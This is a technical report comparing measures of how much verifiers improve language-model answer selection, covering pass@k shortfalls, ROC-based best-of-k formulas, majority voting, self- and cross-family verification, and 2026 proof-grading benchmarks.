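Some of the correct answers that count towards pass@k are lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random among four options on a multiple-choice question, its base accuracy is 25%, but its pass@8 is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. If the verifier then picks one of the eight samples at random, selected accuracy is 25% and the shortfall is 65 points. This shortfall comes from guessing, so it isn't evidence that the model can solve the question but fails to select its correct answer. Guessing hardly affects Jain's shortfall, because an AIME answer can be any integer from 0 to 999 and eight guesses would include the right one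 less than 1% of the time.

Three of the four benchmarks in the Weaver study are multiple choice. With 100 random guesses among four options, pass@100 would be practically 100%. Llama's pass@100 on GPQA Diamond was 81.0%, so it never chose the correct option on about a fifth of the questions, which is far from random guessing. On the other questions, one correct choice in 100 attempts was enough to count, even if its reasoning was bad. A verifier that rejected such an answer because of its reasoning would widen the gap between pass@100 and the accuracy of the selected answers.

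### Choosing between two answers

At k = 2, the selection gain depends on the verifier only through its AUROC on that problem, as Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show. Call this AUROC A. Both answers are correct with probability p², and any choice is then right. One is correct and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), and the verifier then gives the correct one the higher score with probability A, counting ties as half. Selected accuracy is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)A, and subtracting p gives

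selection gain for two samples = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

Pass@2 exceeds base accuracy by p(1 − p), so the recovered share is 2A − 1, whatever the base accuracy. For yes-or-no verdicts, A is balanced accuracy and 2A − 1 is Youden's J. The verifier in the running example has a J of 0.4, which is why the table shows 40%.

The formula requires the AUROC within a problem, because the verifier only compares answers to the same question. The SWE-Bench verifier has an AUROC of 0.79 when pooled across tasks and 0.75 within tasks. With two samples, the pooled figure gives a recovered share of 58%, but the true share is closer to 50%.

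When problems differ, the average selection gain weights each problem's 2A − 1 by p(1 − p). Problems that the generator solves about half the time therefore count most, and the verifier's skill makes no difference on problems that the generator always or never solves.

### The top of the ranking

With more than two samples, AUROC is no longer enough. The verifiers in the next table all have an AUROC of 0.7, and p is 0.2 throughout.

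| Verifier | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 40% of correct answers and no wrong ones | 26.4% | 37.7% | 55.4% | 100.0% |
| Accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones | 26.4% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Accepts all correct answers and 60% of wrong ones | 26.4% | 29.1% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Perfect verifier (pass@k) | 36.0% | 59.0% | 83.2% | 100.0% |

A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer is useful even if it rejects most correct ones, because a developer with many samples needs only one acceptance and can rely on it completely. A verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones is worse, because its acceptances are less reliable and drawing more samples doesn't change that.

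Dorner and colleagues give an exact formula for a single problem in terms of the ROC curve, where T(F) is the true positive rate at the threshold whose false positive rate is F:

best-of-k accuracy = 1 − k(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(k − 1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The formula works by finding the probability that a wrong answer is selected. If the threshold is set at one wrong answer's score, another sampled answer falls below it with probability ψ(F), so all k − 1 others do with probability ψ(F)^(k − 1). For a randomly chosen wrong answer, F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the integral averages this probability over F. Multiplying by k(1 − p), the expected number of wrong answers, gives the probability that one of them has the highest score. With a perfect verifier, T(F) is always 1 and the formula reduces to pass@k.

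As k grows, ψ(F)^(k − 1) shrinks towards zero except where ψ(F) is close to 1, which means at the bottom left of the ROC curve, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches

pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p)

This is the usual formula for precision, with m as the likelihood ratio of the highest scores. In the running example, m is 2, which gives a precision of one third. If the curve starts above the origin because some correct answers outscore every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100%.

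AUROC, by contrast, weighs every part of the curve equally. Small-k results are therefore a poor guide to large-k results, and Dorner and colleagues prove a strong version of this. For any verifier whose best-of-k accuracy eventually levels off below 100%, and any limit on k, there are two other verifiers with almost identical accuracy up to that limit. The accuracy of one eventually reaches 100%, and the accuracy of the other eventually falls to zero.

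Verifiers also diverged in practice. On one GSM8K question answered by Qwen3-1.7B, different verifiers gave nearly the same accuracy with up to three samples, but their accuracies separated with more. Across all of GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers with few samples but differed noticeably with more. For individual questions, the formula predicted accuracy very closely. However, the estimated ROC curve and the simulated selection both used the same 1,000 scored answers, so this result confirms the formula more than its ability to forecast accuracy from a small sample.

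The filtering gain is based on resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. If the ROC curve is concave, this procedure does at least as well as best-of-k for the same average number of samples. Both approach the same limit as the number of samples grows, so the difference matters mainly when samples are few.

### When more samples make things worse

If a verifier's ROC curve is concave, higher scores are always at least as reliable as lower ones, so drawing more samples can't reduce expected accuracy. If the curve isn't concave, more samples can reduce it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) illustrates this with normally distributed scores. When correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, the verifier usually prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, but among many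 samples the highest scores belong to wrong answers.

Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The AUROC is 0.71, about the same as for the verifiers in the table. With p = 0.2, selected accuracy peaks at about 31% with around seven samples. It falls to about 17% by 100 samples, which is worse than random choice, and continues towards zero as more samples are added. Pass@k approaches 100%, so the shortfall approaches its maximum.

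Yano and colleagues estimate the point where the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one as

exp[(difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

In this example the result is e², or about 7.4 samples, which is a rough scale and not the exact optimum. A possible way to stop sampling in time without correctness labels is to fit two bell curves to the verifier's scores, assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers, and stop near the estimated crossover. The assumption is the method's weak point, because it mislabels the curves when the verifier scores wrong answers higher on average.

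Many verifiers give marks instead of finely graded scores. Iyengar handles this case with a sum over the possible marks:

selected accuracy = sum of (chance that the best of k answers has this mark) × (share of answers with this mark that are correct)

In the running example, the only marks are "accept" and "reject". With two samples, both are rejected with probability 0.52², or 27%, and 7.7% of rejected answers are correct. Otherwise, an accepted answer is selected, and a third of accepted answers are correct. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cases give an accuracy of 26.4%, as in the table. With many samples, accuracy approaches the precision of the highest mark. Song and colleagues found that models often give 10 out of 10, so best-of-k selection with such marks soon becomes a random choice among the answers with full marks. Dorner and colleagues averaged five marks per answer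 to separate the scores better.

Iyengar considers a developer who picks at random among accepted answers and counts a problem with none as a failure. The chance that the samples include a correct answer that the verifier accepts is 1 − (1 − tp)^k, and Iyengar shows that accuracy falls below this by at most kf. With a strict verifier, such as a good set of software tests with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the difference for ten samples is at most one percentage point. Any further gap between accuracy and the chance of sampling a correct answer comes from the verifier rejecting correct answers.

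False positives matter more on hard problems, where the developer draws many samples to find a rare correct answer. If a generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the same strict verifier has t = 0.8, precision is only 44%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) estimates the chance that an accepted answer is wrong by multiplying the verifier's false positive rate by the share of wrong answers, then dividing by the observed acceptance rate. By this estimate, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, an answer that passes only after 500 failures has about an even chance of being wrong. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers also found that they were wrong more often when a problem had needed more samples before one passed. Language-model judges underestimated these errors.

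### Majority voting as a verifier

Majority voting selects the most common final answer among the k samples. It produces no separate verdicts, but because it selects an answer, researchers can measure its selection gain and shortfall as they would for any verifier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* does this with 32 samples per question. It defines a positive generation–verification gap as selected accuracy above base accuracy, and finds one for majority voting on three test sets.

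Suppose a generator gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time. A majority vote over enough samples is almost always right if no wrong answer appears more than 30% of the time, but almost always wrong if one wrong answer appears 45% of the time. Pass@k approaches 100% in both cases. On a whole benchmark, the vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems where the correct answer is the most common one. Iyengar reports that majority voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 128 MATH problems stays near 43% while pass@k reaches 98%, so the correct answer was presumably the most common one on about 55 problems. Voting improved on the base accuracy of 27% by 16 points but fell 55 points short of pass@k.

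An answer's score in a vote is the number of samples that agree with it. When the most common answer is wrong, the top-scoring samples are all wrong, so the ROC curve for that problem starts out flat and more samples make the vote less accurate. The formulas for best-of-k don't apply exactly, because each score depends on the other samples, but they give the right direction of change.

Voting also works only when answers repeat. If eight samples give eight different answers and one is correct, each answer gets one vote and the choice is random. Jain found that voting did not fix the selection problem on his AIME problems, where the answers were diverse. A verifier that reads the solutions can still pick out a correct answer that appears only once.

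*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* also used the vote for training, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B whenever its answer matched the majority of its own 32 samples. At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the true answers. When trained on DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems, its accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200 it was giving 1 as the final answer to every problem, which earned the full reward because all the samples agreed. Taking the votes from a fixed copy of the original model kept training stable.

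A model that has collapsed to answering 1 to every problem has no selection shortfall, because its base accuracy, selected accuracy and pass@k all equal the share of problems whose answer is 1. A perfect verifier would also produce a shortfall of zero, and only the collapsed model's low pass@k distinguishes the two cases. A shortfall is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports pass@k and base accuracy.

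## Comparing models that differ in base accuracy

When one model gains 13 points from verification and another gains 9, the first may have the better verifier, or the two may differ only in base accuracy. The table shows how much the gain varies with base accuracy alone. It pairs the verifier from the running example (t = 0.8, f = 0.4) with three generators and treats the benchmark as a single problem.

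| Measure | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 33.3% | 66.7% | 88.9% |
| Verification accuracy | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| Accuracy difference (points) | +44 | +20 | −4 |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Filtering gain (points) | 13.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Headroom-normalised gain | 16.7% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Base-normalised gain | 66.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Selection shortfall, k = 8 (points) | 50.0 | 33.0 | 11.1 |
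| Recovered share, k = 8 | 21% | 34% | 44% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Youden's J | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio, t/f | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The verifier is equally good in all three columns, but each generator ranks first on at least one measure. The weakest has the largest accuracy difference and base-normalised gain, the middle one has the largest filtering gain, and the strongest has the largest headroom-normalised gain and the smallest shortfall. A claim that verification helps strong models more, or less, could therefore result entirely from the choice of measure.

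### Odds before and after filtering

The likelihood ratio stays at 2 because of Bayes' rule. Accepted correct answers make up a share pt of all answers, and accepted wrong answers make up (1 − p)f. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

odds after filtering = pt / ((1 − p)f) = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The first factor on the right is the odds before filtering, so the filter multiplies the odds by t/f, whatever the base accuracy. Here it doubles them, from 1:4 to 1:2 for the weakest generator, from 1:1 to 2:1 for the middle one and from 4:1 to 8:1 for the strongest. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

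log-odds gain = log(t/f)

The log-odds gain is the only measure of improvement in this report that doesn't change with p when t and f are fixed. Calculating it requires only the accuracy before and after filtering, both converted to odds. In the Sudoku experiment of Song and colleagues, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.82% to 25.81% and that of Llama-3.1 70B from 1.68% to 7.18%. Qwen gained about three times as many percentage points, but its odds rose by a factor of 3.6 and Llama's by a factor of 4.5.

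These factors are rough, because the accuracies are averages over many puzzles and the rule applies to one problem at a time. For example, if a generator solves one problem 10% of the time and another 90% of the time, a verifier that doubles the odds on both raises accuracy to 18.2% and 94.7%. The average rises from 50% to 56.5%, which looks as if the verifier multiplied the odds by only 1.3. A generator with many very easy and very hard problems will therefore appear to have a worse verifier than it does. Pooled precision avoids this because it depends on the pooled t and f, but it includes the benefit of skipping hard problems.

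### Where the filtering gain peaks

The filtering gain is largest at a base accuracy that depends only on the likelihood ratio L. Precision is pL / (1 − p + pL), and the gain is precision minus p. Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

L / (1 − p + pL)² = 1, so 1 − p + pL = √L

and therefore

p at the peak = 1 / (1 + √L)

With L = 2, the gain from filtering peaks at a base accuracy of about 41%. Filtering raises this to 59%, crossing the 50% mark, near which a given change in the odds changes accuracy most. With L = 9, the gain peaks at a base accuracy of 25%, which filtering raises to 75%. The better the verifier, the lower the base accuracy at which the gain peaks, and for any useful verifier the peak is below 50%.

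The same derivative shows that filtering with a shared verifier widens the difference between two similar generators if they are below the peak and narrows it if they are above.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to verify every generator's answers. On 181 maths problems with an average success rate between 70% and 80%, the filtering gain was largest for weak-to-medium generators. Filtering also cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the verifier's true negative rate, which was high for weak generators and fell sharply for strong ones.

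Arithmetic could explain much of the narrowing, though. If the two Gemma models had started at 70% and 80.3% accuracy, and GPT-4o had judged both equally well with a likelihood ratio of 6, filtering would have raised them to 93.3% and 96.1%, a difference of 2.7 points. A narrower lead after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the verifier finds one model's errors easier to catch. The true negative rates are better evidence.

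### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues measured those rates on matched samples, with one wrong answer from each generator to the same problems, so a strong generator's errors don't come from harder problems. Even so, when Qwen2.5-72B verified maths answers, its true negative rate fell from 0.68 for answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 0.17 for answers from Qwen3-32B. The rate fell similarly for nearly all the verifiers, and also in knowledge questions and natural-language reasoning. The true positive rate was mostly above 0.7 and rose only slightly with generator strength.

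The false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B rose from 0.32 with the first generator to 0.83 with the second. Since the true positive rate t can't exceed 1, the likelihood ratio t/f can't exceed 1/f, which is 3.1 for the first generator and 1.2 for the second. For a generator that is right 90% of the time, a ratio of 1.2 would raise accuracy to at most 91.6%. If the false positive rate had stayed at 0.32, the limit would have been 96.6%. No verifier could raise this generator's accuracy by more than ten points, but most of the shortfall from those ten points here would come from undetected errors.

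The log-odds gain stays constant if the base accuracy p changes and the verifier's error rates don't. In practice, replacing a weak generator with a strong one changes both, so a measure that is independent of p isn't enough to compare models.

Case studies by Zhou and colleagues suggest why verifiers catch fewer errors by stronger generators. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice. A strong generator may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the solution looks sound. Two Qwen3 verifiers that reasoned at length before their verdicts also caught fewer errors by stronger generators, although, unlike the other verifiers, they caught more errors on easier problems.

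Grading mistakes could exaggerate the trend. If grading wrongly marks 1% of correct answers as errors, those answers make up 16% of the apparent errors of a generator that is right 95% of the time, but less than 1% for one that is right 40% of the time. When a verifier correctly accepts those answers, they are counted as false positives. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent errors with other answer-matching programs and two language models, so grading mistakes probably explain little of the fall from 0.68 to 0.17.

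### Separating the generator from the verifier

In self-verification, a larger model is both a better generator and a better verifier, and the share of wrong answers it has to judge also changes. When users propose the answers instead, Davidson and colleagues can set that share independently.

In a crossed design, every verifier judges every generator's answers, which separates the two roles. In this table of invented numbers, the weak model has a base accuracy of 40% and the strong model 80%. Each cell gives the likelihood ratio and the filtering gain.

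| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | t/f = 2.0, gain 17.1 points | t/f = 1.1, gain 1.5 points |
| Strong verifier | t/f = 4.5, gain 35.0 points | t/f = 2.0, gain 8.9 points |

A study of self-verification would include only the top-left and bottom-right cells. In those cells, the gain halves as models improve, and verification measured by the likelihood ratio doesn't improve at all. The strong verifier is much better than the weak one whichever generator produced the answers, but this advantage disappears in self-verification because the strong verifier has to judge harder errors. The table shows the effect of the verifier down each column and the effect of the generator along each row.

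Song and colleagues built a grid of generators and verifiers from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The verifiers judged answers either by scoring them from 1 to 10 or by the probability they gave to the word "Correct". The filtering gain grew with the size of the verifier when the generator was fixed. It shrank as the generator got larger when the verifier was fixed, which they attribute to larger generators making errors that are harder to detect. A small verifier did not always improve a large generator's answers.

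The grid uses the absolute gain, so differences in base accuracy could explain some of the trend across generators. In the Llama-2 family, however, those differences would make the gain rise with model size. The three models get 12%, 22% and 48% of GSM8K answers right, all below or close to the accuracy at which the filtering gain peaks for a modest verifier. With a constant likelihood ratio of 1.2, the gain would rise from 2.0 points for the smallest model to 4.6 for the largest. It falls instead, which is good evidence that the larger models' errors are harder to catch. The Qwen-2 result is more ambiguous because those models range from 26% to 82% on GSM8K, and the stronger ones are well past the peak.

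Zhou and colleagues also found that models that solved more problems were better at judging answers, with a strong linear correlation when averaged over all problems. On medium problems, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's problem-solving ability. But on hard maths problems it levelled off at about 65%, so a much stronger model was hardly better at judging.

The generator also limits how much a better verifier can help. Zhou and colleagues compared the gains from using GPT-4o as the verifier with those from using the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B. The difference was largest for weak-to-medium generators on problems of medium difficulty, and shrank for strong generators because both verifiers missed most of the strong generators' errors. On natural-language reasoning problems answered by Qwen2.5-72B, each verifier rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected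 more of them than GPT-4o did. A researcher who compared verifiers only on this generator's answers could conclude that verifier strength hardly matters.

### Judging one's own family and other families

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest crossed study, testing 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks. They grouped generator–verifier pairs into self-verification, verification within a family and verification across families, counting the base and post-trained versions of a model as different families. The pooled gain (their "verifier gain") was smallest for self-verification, slightly larger within families and largest across families.

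Lu and colleagues also compared verifiers by their own accuracy on the problems. Better solvers had a higher false positive rate when judging their own or their family's answers, but a slightly lower one when judging other families' answers. They conclude that models are biased towards solutions that resemble their own, and recommend a verifier that "thinks differently" from the generator.

Generator strength is a simpler explanation for part of this. When a strong model judges its own answers, it judges a strong generator, whose errors are hard to catch and whose high base accuracy leaves little room for a gain. When it judges other families, many of the generators are weaker than it is, whereas a weak model mostly judges generators stronger than itself. Stronger verifiers would therefore tend to show smaller gains from self-verification and larger gains across families, even if they had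 no preference for their own work.

To test for bias more directly, Lu and colleagues converted solutions from twelve post-trained models to numerical vectors that represent the solutions' meaning, then compared the vectors to measure how similar two models' solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, and across families the gain was also smaller. But this test has the same difficulty. Two strong models will often write similar solutions because both solutions are correct, so similarity may partly reflect generator strength.

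A second test in the appendix handles this better. It takes the probability that a verifier assigns to a generator's text and subtracts the average across all the verifiers, which removes most of the differences between generators, including differences in strength. When verifiers assigned a generator's text a higher-than-average probability, they still accepted more wrong answers, and the cross-family gain was still smaller. Within families, the gain rose very slightly, contrary to the appendix's summary. The test doesn't remove differences between verifiers, but it is decent evidence that similarity makes errors harder to catch, beyond the effect of generator strength.

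The cleanest comparison would have a generator and an equally able model from another family judge the same set of the generator's answers. Any difference in t/f would then be hard to attribute to base accuracy or to the difficulty of the errors.

### Reasoning training and spontaneous checking

Lu and colleagues also compared base models from two families, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with versions that had received reasoning post-training, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Average problem-solving accuracy rose by 8.2% in Qwen2.5 and 35.4% in Qwen3. In both families, self-verification produced smaller gains and more false positives after post-training, even though the verifiers rejected fewer correct answers. Gains from judging other families' answers increased, especially in Qwen3.

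The smaller gain after training doesn't show that the models became worse at verification, because a large rise in base accuracy can reduce the gain even if judgement doesn't change. A verifier with a likelihood ratio of 2 would gain 17.1 points at a base accuracy of 40% but 10.7 points at 75%. The answers also changed, and the new errors were probably harder to catch. The trained verifiers did better than the base ones when both judged mostly the same outside generators. Part of that improvement comes from the grouping, because a trained model's outside generators include its weaker base siblings, while a base model's include its stronger trained siblings. These siblings are a minority of the generators, so the improvement is probably real.

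Lu and colleagues prefer to explain this by spontaneous checking, which their phrase search found in most outputs by Qwen3 and DeepSeek but in hardly any by Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already fixed the errors it can detect will find few more on a second look.

This explanation works only if the second check misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a generator's first drafts are right half the time, and it redrafts each solution until its internal check accepts one, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.4. Its final answers are then right two thirds of the time. If a separate verification step repeats the same judgements, it accepts every final answer and accuracy stays the same. If its errors are independent of the first check's, the odds that an accepted answer is right double again, and accuracy reaches 80%. The internal check leaves headroom of 33 points, so it can't explain a gain near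 zero unless the model repeats its mistakes when it verifies. A verifier from another family is less likely to repeat them, which would fit the larger gains across families.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) gives some support to the idea that checking can become part of solving. Alternating between training on verification and on generation raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 20.2% to 22.7%. That model was deliberately trained to verify, however, and Lu and colleagues have only a correlation across four model families that differ in many other ways. Phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" also don't prove that a model checked anything. Qwen3 can answer with or without long reasoning, so a more direct test would be to compare its self-verification gain in the two modes, accounting for base accuracy.

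### Do stronger models gain more or less from checking themselves?

Song and colleagues found that the relative gap in self-verification grows with pre-training compute, while Lu and colleagues found that better solvers gain no more from self-verification than weaker ones and that the strongest model families gain very little. Both results can be true of the same models. In this invented example, all three models judge their own answers with a likelihood ratio of 1.3.

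| Base accuracy | Filtering gain | Headroom-normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 points | 13% |
| 70% | 5.2 points | 17% |
| 85% | 3.0 points | 20% |

As model ability increases, Lu and colleagues would report that the gain falls, while Song and colleagues would report that the relative gap rises. Neither trend would reflect a change in how informative the verdicts are.

A gain of practically zero stays small whichever denominator is used. Qwen-1.5 72B had a relative gap of about 15% on GSM8K when it scored its own answers out of ten. A model with 20 points of headroom would need to gain three points to match that. If it gains less than one point, its relative gap is below 5%, and the difference between the two studies is not just a matter of units. Lu and colleagues describe the self-verification gains of Qwen3 and DeepSeek as minimal, so the difference is probably real.

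The models and the set-up are the most likely reasons for the difference in results. Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen-1.5 to Qwen-2.5 period, Llama and Yi, and limited each output to 512 tokens (pieces of words), which leaves little room for a model to revise its work. Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and based their self-verification trend on post-trained models, some of which do revise. The horizontal axes also differ, since Song and colleagues plot the gap against pre-training compute, while Lu and colleagues plot the gain against accuracy. A Qwen3 model can be far more accurate than an older model of similar size because of its later training, and Song and colleagues had no comparable reasoning models. When they tested instruction-tuned models, the relative gap no longer rose consistently with size.

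The two studies agree when the generator and verifier are different models. Song and colleagues found that a larger verifier gains more from a fixed generator, and Lu and colleagues found that better solvers gain more from judging models in other families. The studies disagree only on self-verification, where the generator and verifier change together.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a small comparison using AUROC, which doesn't depend on base accuracy in the way that the gains do. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, self-verification had an AUROC of about 0.77 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 0.89 for one with 7 billion. The average probability that each model assigned to its answer had an AUROC of about 0.56 for both, so the improvement was specific to asking for a judgement. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled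 from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was not a strong self-verifier. These results are consistent with self-verification improving with size within a family and being weaker in some reasoning models, but the evidence about reasoning models comes from a single model, which differs from the Qwen models in more than its reasoning training.

### Measurements on models from 2026

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on university-level proofs. The models wrote proofs for 200 undergraduate problems and 45 problems from doctoral qualifying exams. An automatic verifier trained on expert annotations graded the proofs. The same models then judged a shared pool of 888 proofs that experts had labelled valid or invalid. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

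| Model | Undergraduate proofs correct | t | f | J | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 64.5% | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0% | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
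| GLM-5.2 | 44.5% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0% | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 2.0 |

Every model judged the same proofs, so t and f do not depend on a model's own accuracy or on how hard its own errors are to detect. Models that wrote better proofs tended to judge proofs better, but the relationship was loose. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the second-best undergraduate proofs in this table but accepted 62% of the invalid proofs it judged, while GLM-5.2 wrote far fewer correct proofs and accepted 33%. The correlation between undergraduate score and t/f is about 0.6 across all 11 entries that Kong and colleagues report, which include two settings of GPT-5.5, and about 0.3 without the two weakest models.

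Even with the pool fixed, the ranking of the verifiers depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher J than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 has the higher likelihood ratio, so filtering with it would leave a higher share of correct proofs. Kong and colleagues rank verifiers by "Balanced F1", the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates. Unlike the usual F1, it doesn't depend on p, and it penalises a verifier whose two rates are far apart. GPT-5.2 scores 65.9 on this measure and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54.4.

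They also report stricter scores that require the right reason as well as the right verdict. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but for a sound reason in only 55.1% of cases. The first figure determines the filtering gain, since a filter discards a bad proof whatever the reason for rejecting it.

Combining the columns would not reliably predict how much each model gains from self-verification. If GPT-5.5 judged its own undergraduate proofs as well as it judged the pool, filtering would raise its accuracy from 64.5% to about 84%. But its own errors are probably harder for it to catch than those of the average model in the pool, so the real gain may be much smaller. The pool is also unusually difficult, because Kong and colleagues had a smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge candidate proofs repeatedly and kept those on which its verdicts varied. This selection puts that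 model at a particular disadvantage and partly explains its low score as a verifier.

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) likewise used shared sets of proofs that language models wrote for olympiad problems and people graded. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They describe this difference as small given how much the models differ in size, but it could be large for filtering. If both models accepted 85% of correct proofs, these balanced accuracies would imply false positive rates of 0.32 and 0.10, and likelihood ratios of 2.7 and 8.9.

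The assumption of similar true positive rates is reasonable, because Naik and colleagues found that the smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. On average they did so 13.3 points more often than the frontier models, while the rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. (Naik and colleagues call an accepted flawed proof a false negative, the reverse of the usage here.)

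The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step grading made models reject many correct proofs and reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. A combination of prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three datasets, enough to overtake the frontier models there. A fair comparison of verifiers therefore has to give them all the same answers to judge and give each one a prompt that suits it.

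## Comparing tasks

The accuracy gained by adding a verifier can differ between two tasks even if checking is equally hard on both. The gain can depend on the generator's base accuracy, how much the problems vary in difficulty, the number of possible answers and how plausible the wrong answers are. So if a verifier adds 15 points to a generator's accuracy on maths problems and one point on trivia, maths is not necessarily easier to check.

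Base accuracy has the same effect here as in comparisons between models, but the other three differences need more explanation.

### Problems that a verifier can't affect

Suppose a generator averages 40% on each of two tasks, and a verifier has t = 0.8 and f = 0.4 on every problem in both. On the even task, the generator has a 40% chance of solving each problem. On the mixed task, it always solves 30% of the problems, never solves another 50%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 20%.

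| Measure | Even task | Mixed task |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Verification accuracy | 68% | 68% |
| Youden's J | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pooled filtering gain (points) | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Per-problem filtering gain (points) | 17.1 | 3.3 |
| Pass@8 | 98.3% | 49.9% |
| Selection shortfall, k = 8 (points) | 41.2 | 6.6 |
| Recovered share, k = 8 | 29% | 34% |

The two tasks are equally hard to verify, but the per-problem gain is five times as large on the even task because the verifier can change the outcome on only a fifth of the mixed task's problems. It gains 16.7 points on those and nothing on the rest. The selection shortfall, by contrast, makes verification look much better on the mixed task, where there are few correct answers to miss. The recovered share is the fairest of the three metrics here because it compares the gain with what a perfect verifier could have achieved on the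 same samples.

### The number of answers and the choice of wrong ones

Answer format can create a difference between tasks that test the same knowledge. For example, a model might know 40% of a set of facts and nothing about the rest. When it doesn't know a fact, it guesses the answer, and it verifies by tossing a coin. On open questions its guesses are always wrong, so its base accuracy is 40%. With four options, a quarter of its guesses are right, so its base accuracy is 55%. Verification accuracy is 70% in both formats.

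The accuracy difference is therefore 30 points on open questions and 15 on multiple choice. The pooled filtering gain also falls, from 17.1 points to 12.9. The per-problem gain is zero in both formats because the model's verdicts are informative only on facts it always gets right.

With only two options, rejecting one amounts to choosing the other, so a consistent model verifies exactly as well as it answers.

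The choice of wrong answers matters as much as the format. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a given song held a given position in the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American singles chart, in a particular week. Some false pairings used a random song from the top ten, while others used the song that held the same position a few weeks earlier or later. The models rejected the songs from nearby weeks less often. The difference was largest for songs one week away and had faded by five weeks. Since the models and chart positions were the same, a researcher could make this task look easier or harder to verify just by choosing different false songs.

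### Near-zero gains on Natural Questions

Song and colleagues expected verification to add little on factual questions. They reasoned that a model can answer a trivia question only if the relevant fact was in its training data, and that judging an answer depends on the same fact. They tested this on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, and counted an answer as correct if it was on the dataset's list of accepted answers.

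| Model | Base accuracy | Gain, quantile threshold | Gain, fixed threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 6.51% | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 13.87% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 29.09% | 0.79 | −0.05 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 41.45% | 0.28 | −0.05 |

None of the 21 models gained as much as one point, and with the quantile threshold all seven Qwen-1.5 models lost accuracy. Song and colleagues call the task "unimprovable" and conclude that factual tasks have no significant gap.

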